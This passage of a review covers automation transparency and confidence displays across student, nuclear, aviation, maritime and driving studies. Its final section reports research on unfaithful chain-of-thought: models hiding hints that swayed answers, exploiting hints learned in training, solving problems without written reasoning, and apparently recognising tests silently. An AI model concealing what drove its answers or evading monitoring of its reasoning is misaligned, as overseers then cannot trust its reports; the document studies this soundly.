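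People were less inclined to agree with the aid when it was only somewhat confident than when it was highly confident. They also took 1.7 seconds longer and rated their workload higher. Despite the extra time, they were more suspicious of right and wrong advice alike and not significantly better at telling the two apart, as measured by d′. The researchers attribute the lack of an overall effect to the equal number of missions with each label, which made the two shifts in agreement roughly cancel out.

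People who saw no labels were about as good at rejecting wrong advice as people who saw "somewhat confident". When the label was "highly confident", people rejected only 64% of the wrong advice. The labels therefore seem to have reduced people's caution when the aid was highly confident more than they increased it when the aid was less confident. This interpretation is tentative, because the researchers did not test the comparison and each person saw only ten wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident".

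The graphs and the labels also did not reinforce each other. When the aid was highly confident but wrong, people rejected 62% of its advice with the low-transparency display and 67% with the high-transparency one. For somewhat confident advice, the figures were 74% and 75%. The interaction was not significant. This counts against the idea that people would read the graphs mainly when the aid was less confident. However, participants had 25 seconds per mission and no other task, so they had little need to be selective.

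Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), in *Correction*, fixed one mistake in the article. A table had exchanged the average hit rates for the two displays, so that people seemed to have accepted less of the right advice with high transparency (86%) than with low (91%). The correct order is the reverse, as the article's text and its other tables already indicated. The correction does not affect the results for confidence. (The article's detailed table of decision times also seems to have two entries exchanged, since they don't average to the totals given elsewhere. The correction does not mention this, and no conclusion depends on it.)

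### Graded alarms

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two experiments published in 2014, one by Wiczorek and Manzey and one by the same pair with Zirk, in which people performed better with "likelihood alarms" than with ordinary alarms. An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high", while a likelihood alarm adds at least one in between, such as "potentially too high". The added states presumably helped because people could better estimate how likely each alert was to be real.

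Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants in the alarm experiments also had to do a second task by hand, while their own participants did not. This difference could well explain the different results. Operators with plenty of time can check everything, so knowing which cases are doubtful saves them only some effort, whereas busy operators have to leave some alarms unchecked and can use the grade to choose which.

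The invented collision warning shows how large this benefit can be. In 10,000 encounters, it sounded 590 times, and 95 of those alarms were real. Suppose a graded version shows red for 70 of the real alarms and 45 of the false ones, and amber for the rest. An officer with time to investigate only 115 alarms could check the red ones and find 70 dangerous ships. With the ordinary alarm, 115 alarms chosen at random would include about 19 real ones. Both versions detect the same ships, and the officer investigates the same number of alarms.

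The drawback of this improvement is that 25 dangerous ships get an amber light. With these numbers, 19 out of 20 amber alarms are for ships that pose no danger, and an officer who learns this may stop looking at amber alarms even when there is time.

### When a confidence figure can improve decisions

A confidence figure is useful only if it changes what the operator should do. Suppose there are two options, and the aid is right with probability p in cases with a given confidence label. The operator is right with probability p when accepting the advice, 1 − p when taking the other option, and h when ignoring the aid and working out the answer alone. The best policy for that label is the one most likely to be right.

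If label i appears in a share sᵢ of the cases, the gain from seeing the labels is

Σ sᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ, hᵢ) − max(Σ sᵢpᵢ, Σ sᵢ(1 − pᵢ), Σ sᵢhᵢ)

The first term is the accuracy of someone who chooses the best policy for each label, and the second is the accuracy of someone who must use the single best policy for every case. If the same policy is best for every label, the two terms are equal and the labels don't help, however accurate they are.

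The table shows this for the accuracies in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues and by McGuirl and Sarter, with each label assumed to appear in half of the cases. The last row is an invented example.

| Accuracy of advice: high label, low label | Accuracy of the person alone | Best single policy | Best use of the labels | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 60% | 50% (guessing) | Accept everything: 75% | Accept everything: 75% | 0 |
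| 90%, 60% | 83% | Work alone: 83% | Accept high, work alone on low: 86.5% | 3.5 points |
| 89%, 25% | 50% (guessing) | Accept everything: 57% | Accept high, reject low: 82% | 25 points |
| 90%, 60% | 85% on high cases, 55% on low | Accept everything: 75% | Accept everything: 75% | 0 |

Advice that is 60% likely to be right is still better than a guess, so someone who can't judge a mission should accept the advice. Rejecting it would be right only 40% of the time. With McGuirl and Sarter's aid, however, the pilots did well to reject advice that was right only 25% of the time, even if they had no opinion of their own.

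This makes the pilots' improvement less surprising, and harder to repeat with a well-designed aid. If there are only two possible responses, an aid whose advice is right 25% of the time could be right 75% of the time if the designer reversed its advice. The confidence display would then be correcting a fault that the designer could have removed. With three or more options, the advice can't be reversed, and rejecting it doesn't tell the operator which of the remaining options to choose.

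The stakes also affect whether a label matters. If accepting wrong advice is k times as bad as rejecting right advice, someone with no other information should accept advice only when

p > k / (1 + k)

When accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, the operator should accept any advice that is more than 50% likely to be correct. Tatasciore and colleagues' labels, 60% and 90%, are both above this threshold, so the operator should accept the advice under either label. When accepting wrong advice is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 83%, and the operator should accept the 90% advice and reject the 60% advice. The right decision depends on the label in this way whenever accepting wrong advice is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

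All this assumes that the figures are calibrated, meaning that advice labelled 60% is right 60% of the time. If an operator who is right 85% of the time alone sees 78% beside advice that is always right, as happened on the easy problems in Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, it makes sense to ignore the aid, even though following it would raise accuracy by 15 points. The displayed confidence also has to vary enough to change which action is best. An aid that is right 75% of the time and displays "75%" beside every suggestion is perfectly calibrated, but the display gives operators no more information than they would get from being told the figure in training.

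The operator must also have a better option than accepting the advice in the doubtful cases. Students had one in the vehicle task, because the aid's mistakes were oversights, such as a missed storm, and the students had chosen the right vehicle on about 83% of their practice missions without any aid. In the ship-steering task, the aid's confidence was lowest when the two turns were almost equally safe, which is also when people find it hardest to choose. Telling students that the aid's confidence was low gave them no better way to decide. Many real aids are probably more like the ship-steering aid, since fog that interferes with a sensor often blocks the lookout's view too.

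#### Combining the aid's evidence with one's own

People can combine an aid's advice with what they see, rather than simply accepting or ignoring it. If their errors and the aid's are independent, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, they can do this by multiplying the odds. Suppose that someone looking at coloured dots thinks the odds are 4:1 that most are blue, and the aid's answer is orange. If the aid's odds are only 1.5:1 (60%), the combined odds are 4/1.5, or about 2.7:1 in favour of blue, so the person should still answer blue. If the aid's odds are 39:1, the combined odds are nearly 10:1 in favour of orange, so the person should switch to orange. An aid that only names a colour doesn't give the person enough information to tell these two cases apart.

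By this reasoning, seeing the strength of the aid's evidence should have helped Bartlett and McCarley's participants. It didn't, which suggests that the arithmetic leaves out a practical limit. People don't multiply odds in their heads, and they may not have a clear idea of how strong their own evidence is.

Students in the vehicle task were also combining evidence, since they were right on about 84% of missions without labels, well above the aid's 75%. The labels therefore had less room to improve their decisions, and signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much. Without labels, a person with a d′ of 1.9, close to the experiment's average, who cares equally about both kinds of error would make about 86.4 correct decisions in 100 missions with the best possible threshold. Using the labels perfectly, with one threshold for "somewhat confident" advice and another for "highly confident"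 advice, the same person would make about 88.0. Participants actually made about 85 with labels and 84 without.

By the same calculation, the best c was about −0.2 for "somewhat confident" advice, almost exactly the participants' average, and about −1.2 for "highly confident" advice, where they averaged only −0.5. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, participants should have trusted the highly confident advice more, even though they were already missing over a third of the mistakes in it. In a job where accepting wrong advice is much worse, the label may already have made them too trusting.

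Perfect use of the labels would have raised overall d′ by about 0.2. The difference between the two groups had a standard error of about 0.15, so the experiment would usually have failed to detect even that improvement. The null result is good evidence that these labels do not help much in this task, but that already follows from the 0.2 maximum.

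## Tests with professional operators and drivers

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, who judged one recommendation at a time and had little else to do. Nuclear operators, pilots, ships' officers and drivers have to control a process or a vehicle while they read what the automation shows them. Fewer experiments have tested these groups, and the results differ on whether transparency helps and what drawbacks it has.

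### Nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The first two concerned automation that looks after individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define the five kinds involved:

- Interlocks block actions in safety-critical situations.
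- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections keep it within its safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

Such devices can confuse an operator who can't see them at work. If a pump doesn't start, for example, it may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the first two experiments appear to confirm the benefits of transparency for this kind of automation.

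*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes how licensed operators handled two types of automation malfunction. The data probably come from two experiments that the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, ran around 2000. One interface gave operators explicit graphical and verbal feedback about what the automation was doing, while the other left them to infer it. In the first experiment, the explicit feedback had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the researchers learned what to change in the design. In the second, it had a clear benefit.

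If these are the same experiments, the support from the first one depends on how researchers analyse it. The benefit may also have depended on improvements to the display, since the first version used the same idea and had no clear effect.

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and took control of the plant, and dedicated displays represented it as an agent. The benefits found in the first two experiments did not reappear. This result alone is not evidence of harm, but other accounts of what seems to be the same experiment suggest some harm.

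*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian industry forum, reproduces Jamieson's slides about an agent called Plant Automation, which took a reactor from a cold start to 50% power. A circular display showed the agent's progress, with each sector representing part of the start-up procedure. Another area showed the current step and any alarms. If the agent met a problem, such as one with the turbine's seal steam, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue".

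According to the slides, overall task performance was no different "with PA" (Plant Automation) than without, and operators became worse at detecting problems. The displays increased operators' trust in the automation. They liked the design, which gave them a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. But they were unsure what to do when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it.

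It is unclear whether the comparison condition lacked the agent or only its displays, so either the agent or the displays could have caused the poorer detection. Skraaning and colleagues later described a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded and distracted operators, which suggests that the displays were at least partly responsible.

Jamieson and Skraaning also searched the 2009 data for moments when crews had lost track of the plant. During the sessions, a process expert had pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be "out of the loop". The researchers combined this record with measures of situation awareness and performance, recordings and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, but specialists who examined them didn't find the expected loss of performance. If the crews hadn't lost track of the plant, there was little for a display meant to keep them informed to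 improve.

These operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so they may have watched it closely. A crew that had used it for a year without trouble might have paid less attention, and might then have needed the display more. The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, so it differs from the first two in several ways besides the type of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson sensibly advise caution about agents without concluding that transparency can't work for them.

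### Army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. In a desktop simulation of cockpit work, each aviator did four tasks at once: responding to warning lights, retuning radios after spoken messages, keeping a drifting circle on a target and pumping fuel between tanks.

The software used a model to estimate how much mental work the current combination of tasks required. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the automation either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, it either suggested handing a task back or handed it back without asking. The automation performed about as well as a novice or slightly better, with a target score of 85% for the circle and 80% for the other tasks.

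Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of the two methods of handing over tasks and two displays. The opaque display had only the switches for the automation. The transparent display added a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. The panel also gave aviators some control over how the automation made its decisions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of seeing more and having more control.

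Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload (partial η² = .35) and that the opaque one gave aviators better comprehension and projection (partial η² = .29 for overall situation awareness). They recommend opaque displays as the default in Army aviation. However, their own averages are inconsistent with much of this. The table combines the two handover methods and gives performance scores in their original direction, so higher is better. The effect size, partial η², is the share of the variation that the display accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors in the experiment.

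| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Corrected p | Partial η² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload rated after the session (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | .765 | 0 |
| Workload rated during the session (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | .563 | .03 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | < .001 | .92 |
| Score on the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | .001 | .46 |
| Comprehension questions (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | .006 | .35 |
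| Projection questions (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | < .001 | .62 |
| Average revisits to the circle task | 3.6 | 2.9 | .009 | .32 |

Aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. With the transparent display, they multitasked more efficiently, responded better to the lights and were much better at predicting what would happen next. Only their comprehension was worse.

The discrepancy probably comes from reversed scales. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would indicate greater workload, but then seem to have read high values on a combined measure as good performance. Similarly, for situation awareness, the opaque display scored higher on the combined measure that separated the two displays. Vogl and colleagues took this as a sign of better projection, although projection had a negative weight in that measure.

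Swapping the column labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the opaque display would then be better for projection but worse for comprehension. The opaque display isn't better for both under either labelling. Vogl and colleagues even credit transparency with "supporting projection" in their conclusion.

The experiment provides some evidence that the extra panel had a drawback. Aviators looked back at the circle and the fuel tanks less often when the panel was present, as one would expect if it drew their attention away. The drop in comprehension could have the same cause.

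The panel's effect also depended on who decided when the automation took over tasks. When the automation took tasks without asking, the panel raised projection scores from 0.21 to 0.72 but lowered comprehension from 0.70 to 0.57. When aviators made the decision themselves, projection rose only from 0.36 to 0.54, and comprehension hardly changed (0.85 and 0.82). People who can't control when the automation acts may have more use for a display that shows when it is about to act. But the projection questions weren't all about the automation; one was about how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

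Letting aviators decide whether to switch on the automation raised their average comprehension score from 0.64 to 0.84, a larger effect than the display had. The improvement may partly reflect memory of their own actions, because one question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who switched the automation on. Aviators who could decide also spent less time watching the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust. Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = .098).

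### Ships' navigators

Ship supervisors may in future work on shore. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe describes operators who monitor a ship remotely, assist it and take over when necessary. Without the view from the bridge window, they would depend more on what the system displays.

In the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe describes developing a display for such work. He first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know to avoid collisions, then refined the design in workshops with five navigators. The design therefore started from the navigators' needs, unlike Vogl's panel, which shows the variables that the automation's rules use.

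In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested the approach with the 34 navigators mentioned at the beginning. The navigators interpreted what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The study compared four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

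More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic increased workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency.

Part of the gain in awareness is unsurprising, because questions about the system's reasoning are easier to answer when the reasoning is on the screen. The results for complex traffic are more informative. Complexity generally impaired situation awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect for the second level, comprehension. Navigators could therefore follow the system's reasoning in heavy traffic, when it would be hardest to work out themselves.

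The experiment measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether the navigators would have overruled a bad manoeuvre. In the student experiments, people could often recognise mistakes in an aid's information but still accepted much of its wrong advice.

*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a test closer to normal work on the bridge. Navigators in a full-mission simulator saw a suggested route and the symbols for approaching ships on the electronic chart. In line with the navigation rules, the route either avoided a collision or kept to the present course and speed. Afterwards the navigators discussed how trustworthy and interpretable the system was and suggested improvements. Such interviews can reveal what a display lacks, but operators may like a display that doesn't help them, as the crews in the Halden simulator seem to have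 done.

### Drivers

Drivers of automated cars may have only seconds to take over, and most have no special training. Researchers have therefore tested simpler displays, which mainly show the driver when the automation's uncertainty is high.

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people do other tasks in a simulated highly automated car and step in when necessary. Some of them saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin, than drivers without the symbol. They also seemed to have better situation awareness, understood better that the automation could fail, and trusted it more.

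*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study of 59 drivers. Some saw a continuous indication of how well the car could currently drive itself. These drivers took control faster than the others when they needed to, even though they had spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the automation less.

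The information helped drivers take over in both experiments, but it raised their trust in the car in one and lowered it in the other. Perhaps drivers who already expect a car to make mistakes trust it more when it shows its uncertainty, while drivers who had assumed it was infallible trust it less.

In Helldin's experiment, drivers who saw the uncertainty indicator took over faster but paid less attention to the road. This trade-off is good if the system always detects when it is uncertain. But if it mistakes a lorry for open sky with high confidence, the indicator will show no problem, and a driver who has learned to rely on it may be looking at a phone.

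*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) tested a broader kind of disclosure in complex urban traffic, in which the car shared its situation awareness with the driver. Drivers took no longer to respond when they had to take over, so there was no sign that the extra information slowed them down. They also switched the automation off less often, but counting disengagements can't show whether they had previously been switching off automation that was coping well or whether some of the interventions they no longer made would have prevented an accident.

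### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Setting | What the display adds | The person's other work | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear, component automation | Feedback about what individual devices are doing | Running the plant | Performance improved, at least in one experiment |
| Nuclear, plant-wide agent | Dedicated displays of the agent's progress | Supporting the agent and watching the plant | No benefit found |
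| Army aviation | A separate panel with workload and thresholds | Up to four tasks at once | Better projection and multitasking, worse comprehension |
| Ships | The system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs | None (interpreting the system was the task) | Better awareness, but slower when reasoning was shown |
| Cars, 2013 experiments | A sign of the automation's uncertainty | Activities other than driving | Safer or faster takeovers |

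In an earlier review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found that the effects of transparency varied with how far designers had integrated the information into the display people use for their main task. When a ship's predicted path is drawn on the chart, an officer looking at the ship can see the path without looking elsewhere. A separate panel requires another glance, and the officer has to match what it shows with the right ship. The aviators' less frequent looks at the circle and fuel tasks fit this explanation.

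Integration can clutter the main display. If the chart shows a predicted path, a danger zone and a rule for each of twenty ships, the lines may hide a fishing boat that the operator needs to see. A designer can reduce the clutter by showing these details only for ships that affect the manoeuvre, but this works only if the system identifies those ships correctly.

The navigators could give the display their full attention, while the aviators had to take attention away from something else to read theirs. This may explain why transparency seemed only to slow the navigators down. Extra information doesn't affect workload consistently, though. In an experiment on fishing with autonomous systems, Amanda Bond of Soar Technology compared low, medium and high transparency. Performance and situation awareness stayed the same, but participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased.

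A few extra seconds to understand a manoeuvre matter little when two ships are twenty minutes apart, but more at close quarters, where the system may also change its plan. The planner that Jose and colleagues describe recalculates its path every five seconds, so an officer who needs ten seconds to read the reasons could be reading about a manoeuvre the system has already replaced. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to take care when applying their results to time-critical work. A single sign of uncertainty suits a car better because the driver can read it at a glance.

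What operators need to know depends on whether the automation is a component or an agent. An operator who learns that an interlock is blocking a pump usually knows what to do next. When an agent carries out a long procedure, operators have more questions, such as what it will do after the current step and how to help it when it stops. The Halden operators could see that the agent had paused but were unsure how to proceed. They needed better controls and guidance about their own role, rather than more information about the agent's progress.

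Jamieson's slides similarly distinguish between viewing automation as a machine, whose main fault is that it is opaque, and as an agent, whose main fault is that it works in isolation. On this account, designers should address the first fault by making the automation visible and the second by letting people direct it. The third experiment may have tried to fix a system that worked in isolation by making it more visible.

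The cars' displays warned drivers that the automation might fail, which is what they needed to know to take over in time. Vogl's panel showed when the automation would take or return a task, but not how well it would perform that task. Even someone who understood the panel perfectly couldn't have used it to catch the automation's mistakes, so it is unsurprising that the panel improved predictions more than trust.

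These explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments tests one separately from the others. Researchers could test the first by showing the same facts on the main display and on a separate panel, with the same crews and tasks. Until then, the contrast between component automation and agents could be due to the separate displays, the operators' inexperience with the agent or the design of the controls.

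### Constant disclosure, disclosure on demand and disclosure by phase

Some researchers want to restrict when a transparency display appears, because reading it takes attention. Vogl and colleagues would provide transparency during training, rehearsal and quieter phases of a flight, or when the pilot asks for it. In *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, Midwood (2026) argues, without new data, that indiscriminate disclosure can add to a fighter pilot's workload. In combat, a recommendation with a brief reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful than an exhaustive explanation.

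The difficulty is that a busy phase is when reading costs most, but also often when mistakes do most harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flight has 45 quiet minutes and 15 busy ones. Each minute that a panel is visible, it prevents an average loss of 0.4 units by exposing problems. Reading it costs 0.1 units in a quiet minute and 1.0 in a busy one. The net benefit of showing it all the time is

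45 × (0.4 − 0.1) + 15 × (0.4 − 1.0) = 13.5 − 9 = 4.5

Hiding the panel in the busy phase would raise the benefit to 13.5 units. But if problems in that phase are more frequent or more serious, so that the panel prevents a loss of 1.5 units a minute there, the second term becomes 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. Constant disclosure is then worth 21 units, and hiding the panel in the busy phase would reduce the benefit by more than a third.

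For ships, at least, the busy phases seem to be the dangerous ones. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 publications on autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An operator who has just taken control needs to know what the automation was doing and why it handed over control. A rule that hides information whenever workload is high would hide these details during the handover.

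Showing information only on request avoids clutter and leaves the choice to the operator, but the operator has to suspect something is wrong before asking. The crew of the 747 whose autopilot was quietly compensating for a failing engine would have had little reason to open a panel on the autopilot's effort. In the vehicle-management task, students who could choose the detailed display didn't do so significantly more often when the stakes were higher. Professionals might choose better, but Vogl and colleagues didn't test this, because their panel was either visible for a whole session or absent.

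Their experiment also had no quiet phase to compare with a busy one, so the advice to vary disclosure by phase is an extrapolation, even apart from the problem with the direction of their results.

Zhang and colleagues propose a more flexible system, which would estimate the operator's state in real time and adjust what it explains and when. They hope this would prevent overload and help operators take over in time. The proposal depends on measuring the operator's state correctly, but Midwood warns that heart rate, brain activity and eye movements can each reflect several processes and vary from person to person. Vogl and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating workload from a scenario given to the software in advance, which isn't possible on a real flight.

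An adaptive display can also surprise operators. If information disappears when the system classifies the operator as overloaded, the operator may not know whether a warning has cleared or has only been hidden. Pilots already have trouble with autopilots that change modes without pilot input. Display changes tied to known phases, such as an approach to harbour, would be predictable, and operators could practise with them.

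A constant display is useful even when nobody suspects a problem, and operators can learn where to look. If training covers what rarely changes, such as the thresholds on Vogl's panel, the display needs to show only the system's current action, its next action and any uncertainty about its inputs. The reasons for those actions could appear on request, and automatically when the system detects that one of its assumptions has failed. A collision-avoidance aid, for example, might always show the planned path and highlight a ferry as soon as it departs from its predicted course.

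This compromise fits the results with drivers and navigators, but it hasn't been tested as a whole. A good test would compare constant, requested and phase-based disclosure with the same professional operators. It would include failures in both quiet and busy periods, including some that the system doesn't detect. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* points out that the literature lacks reflections on real crews' experiences with automation designed in this way. Records from ships and aircraft in service could show which information operators look for when something goes wrong, and whether they still look at a constant display after months without problems.

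## Explanations and confidence from AI systems

In the vehicle-management task, the graphs show the numbers that the Recommender uses. A learned model has no comparable calculation that a designer could graph. Its developers train it on examples, and it stores what it learns as millions or billions of numerical weights. While it runs, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers that people can't read. A designer who wants to show reasons beside the model's advice has to either use a separate method to estimate what influenced the model or have the model write an account of its own reasoning.

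Both approaches raise the question of whether a disclosed reason or confidence level is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. The Recommender's graph is faithful by construction. For written reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

A reason can be faithful without being good, as when the Recommender's graph omits a storm and so faithfully shows a mistake. The reverse is also possible. Suppose that a ship's aid suggests a turn to starboard because most turns in its training data went that way, but displays the navigation rule for ships meeting head-on. If the rule applies, the officer can safely accept the turn. But an officer who concludes that the aid follows the rules may later trust it where the rules require something else.

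### Reasons from a separate method

LIME, a widely used method, explains a model's output without access to the model's internal workings. To explain why a model classified a review as positive, LIME removes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. The words with the largest weights become the explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used LIME in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* to highlight words in reviews of beers and books.

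The formula only approximates the model, and only for texts similar to this review. If the model responds to "not" and "bad" in combination, separate weights for the two words may misrepresent how it used them. Readers cannot tell from the highlighted words how close the approximation is.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before giving a final answer. This text, called a chain of thought, could show operators how the model reached its answer, provided it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and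 a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

The AI company Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training that rewards only results may make this worse. When such training taught a model to exploit hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. Young also used a second method that first looked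 for telltale phrases, then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
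| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert's opinion. The phrase search counted any chain of thought that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. Even a mention might be useful to a reader, because it shows that someone had suggested the answer.

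The lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5% for the supposed earlier choice, may be too low. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the favoured option to the top of the list, changed about 3% of answers (186 of 5,976). If chance changed as many in the earlier-choice test, it would account for over a quarter of the 650 changed answers. Excluding them could raise the rate to about 50%.

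DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a buyer can't treat it as a fixed property of the product.

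People who use these models often read only the final answer, which usually didn't mention the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote little else in their answers because the instructions asked for exactly one option.

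A whole chain of thought can take users a long time to read. The typical length ranged from 827 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one model to 3,818 for another. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading it would take between two and a half and twelve minutes for one multiple-choice question, which is long enough for many people to answer the question themselves.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for inconsistent answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether ship A is longer than ship B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the repeated "yes" suggests that something other than the arguments produced the answers. Reasoning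 models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may leave the decisive step out of its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this ability and models' ability to control what they write in their chain of thought. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

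### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also try to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of a language model. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into the numbers. The researchers train both to make the reconstructed numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

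During safety checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not written this down. The researchers had to support these findings with independent methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could contain a false statement that doesn't harm the reconstruction, and a reader couldn't tell it from the true ones.

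Lindsey writes that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The specialists who use them are looking for misbehaviour and have time to confirm a suspicion by other means. A doctor or ship's officer who saw such a translation beside a recommendation would have no other method at hand for checking it.

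### Explanations that increased agreement

A faithful explanation can still fail to improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all earlier user studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In one study, people trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their scores.

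Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews, compared with 85–87% for people in pilot tests. In the third task, participants answered logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and each condition had about 100 participants who had passed a screening test.

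Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's verdict alone or both possible verdicts. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument prepared by one of the researchers.

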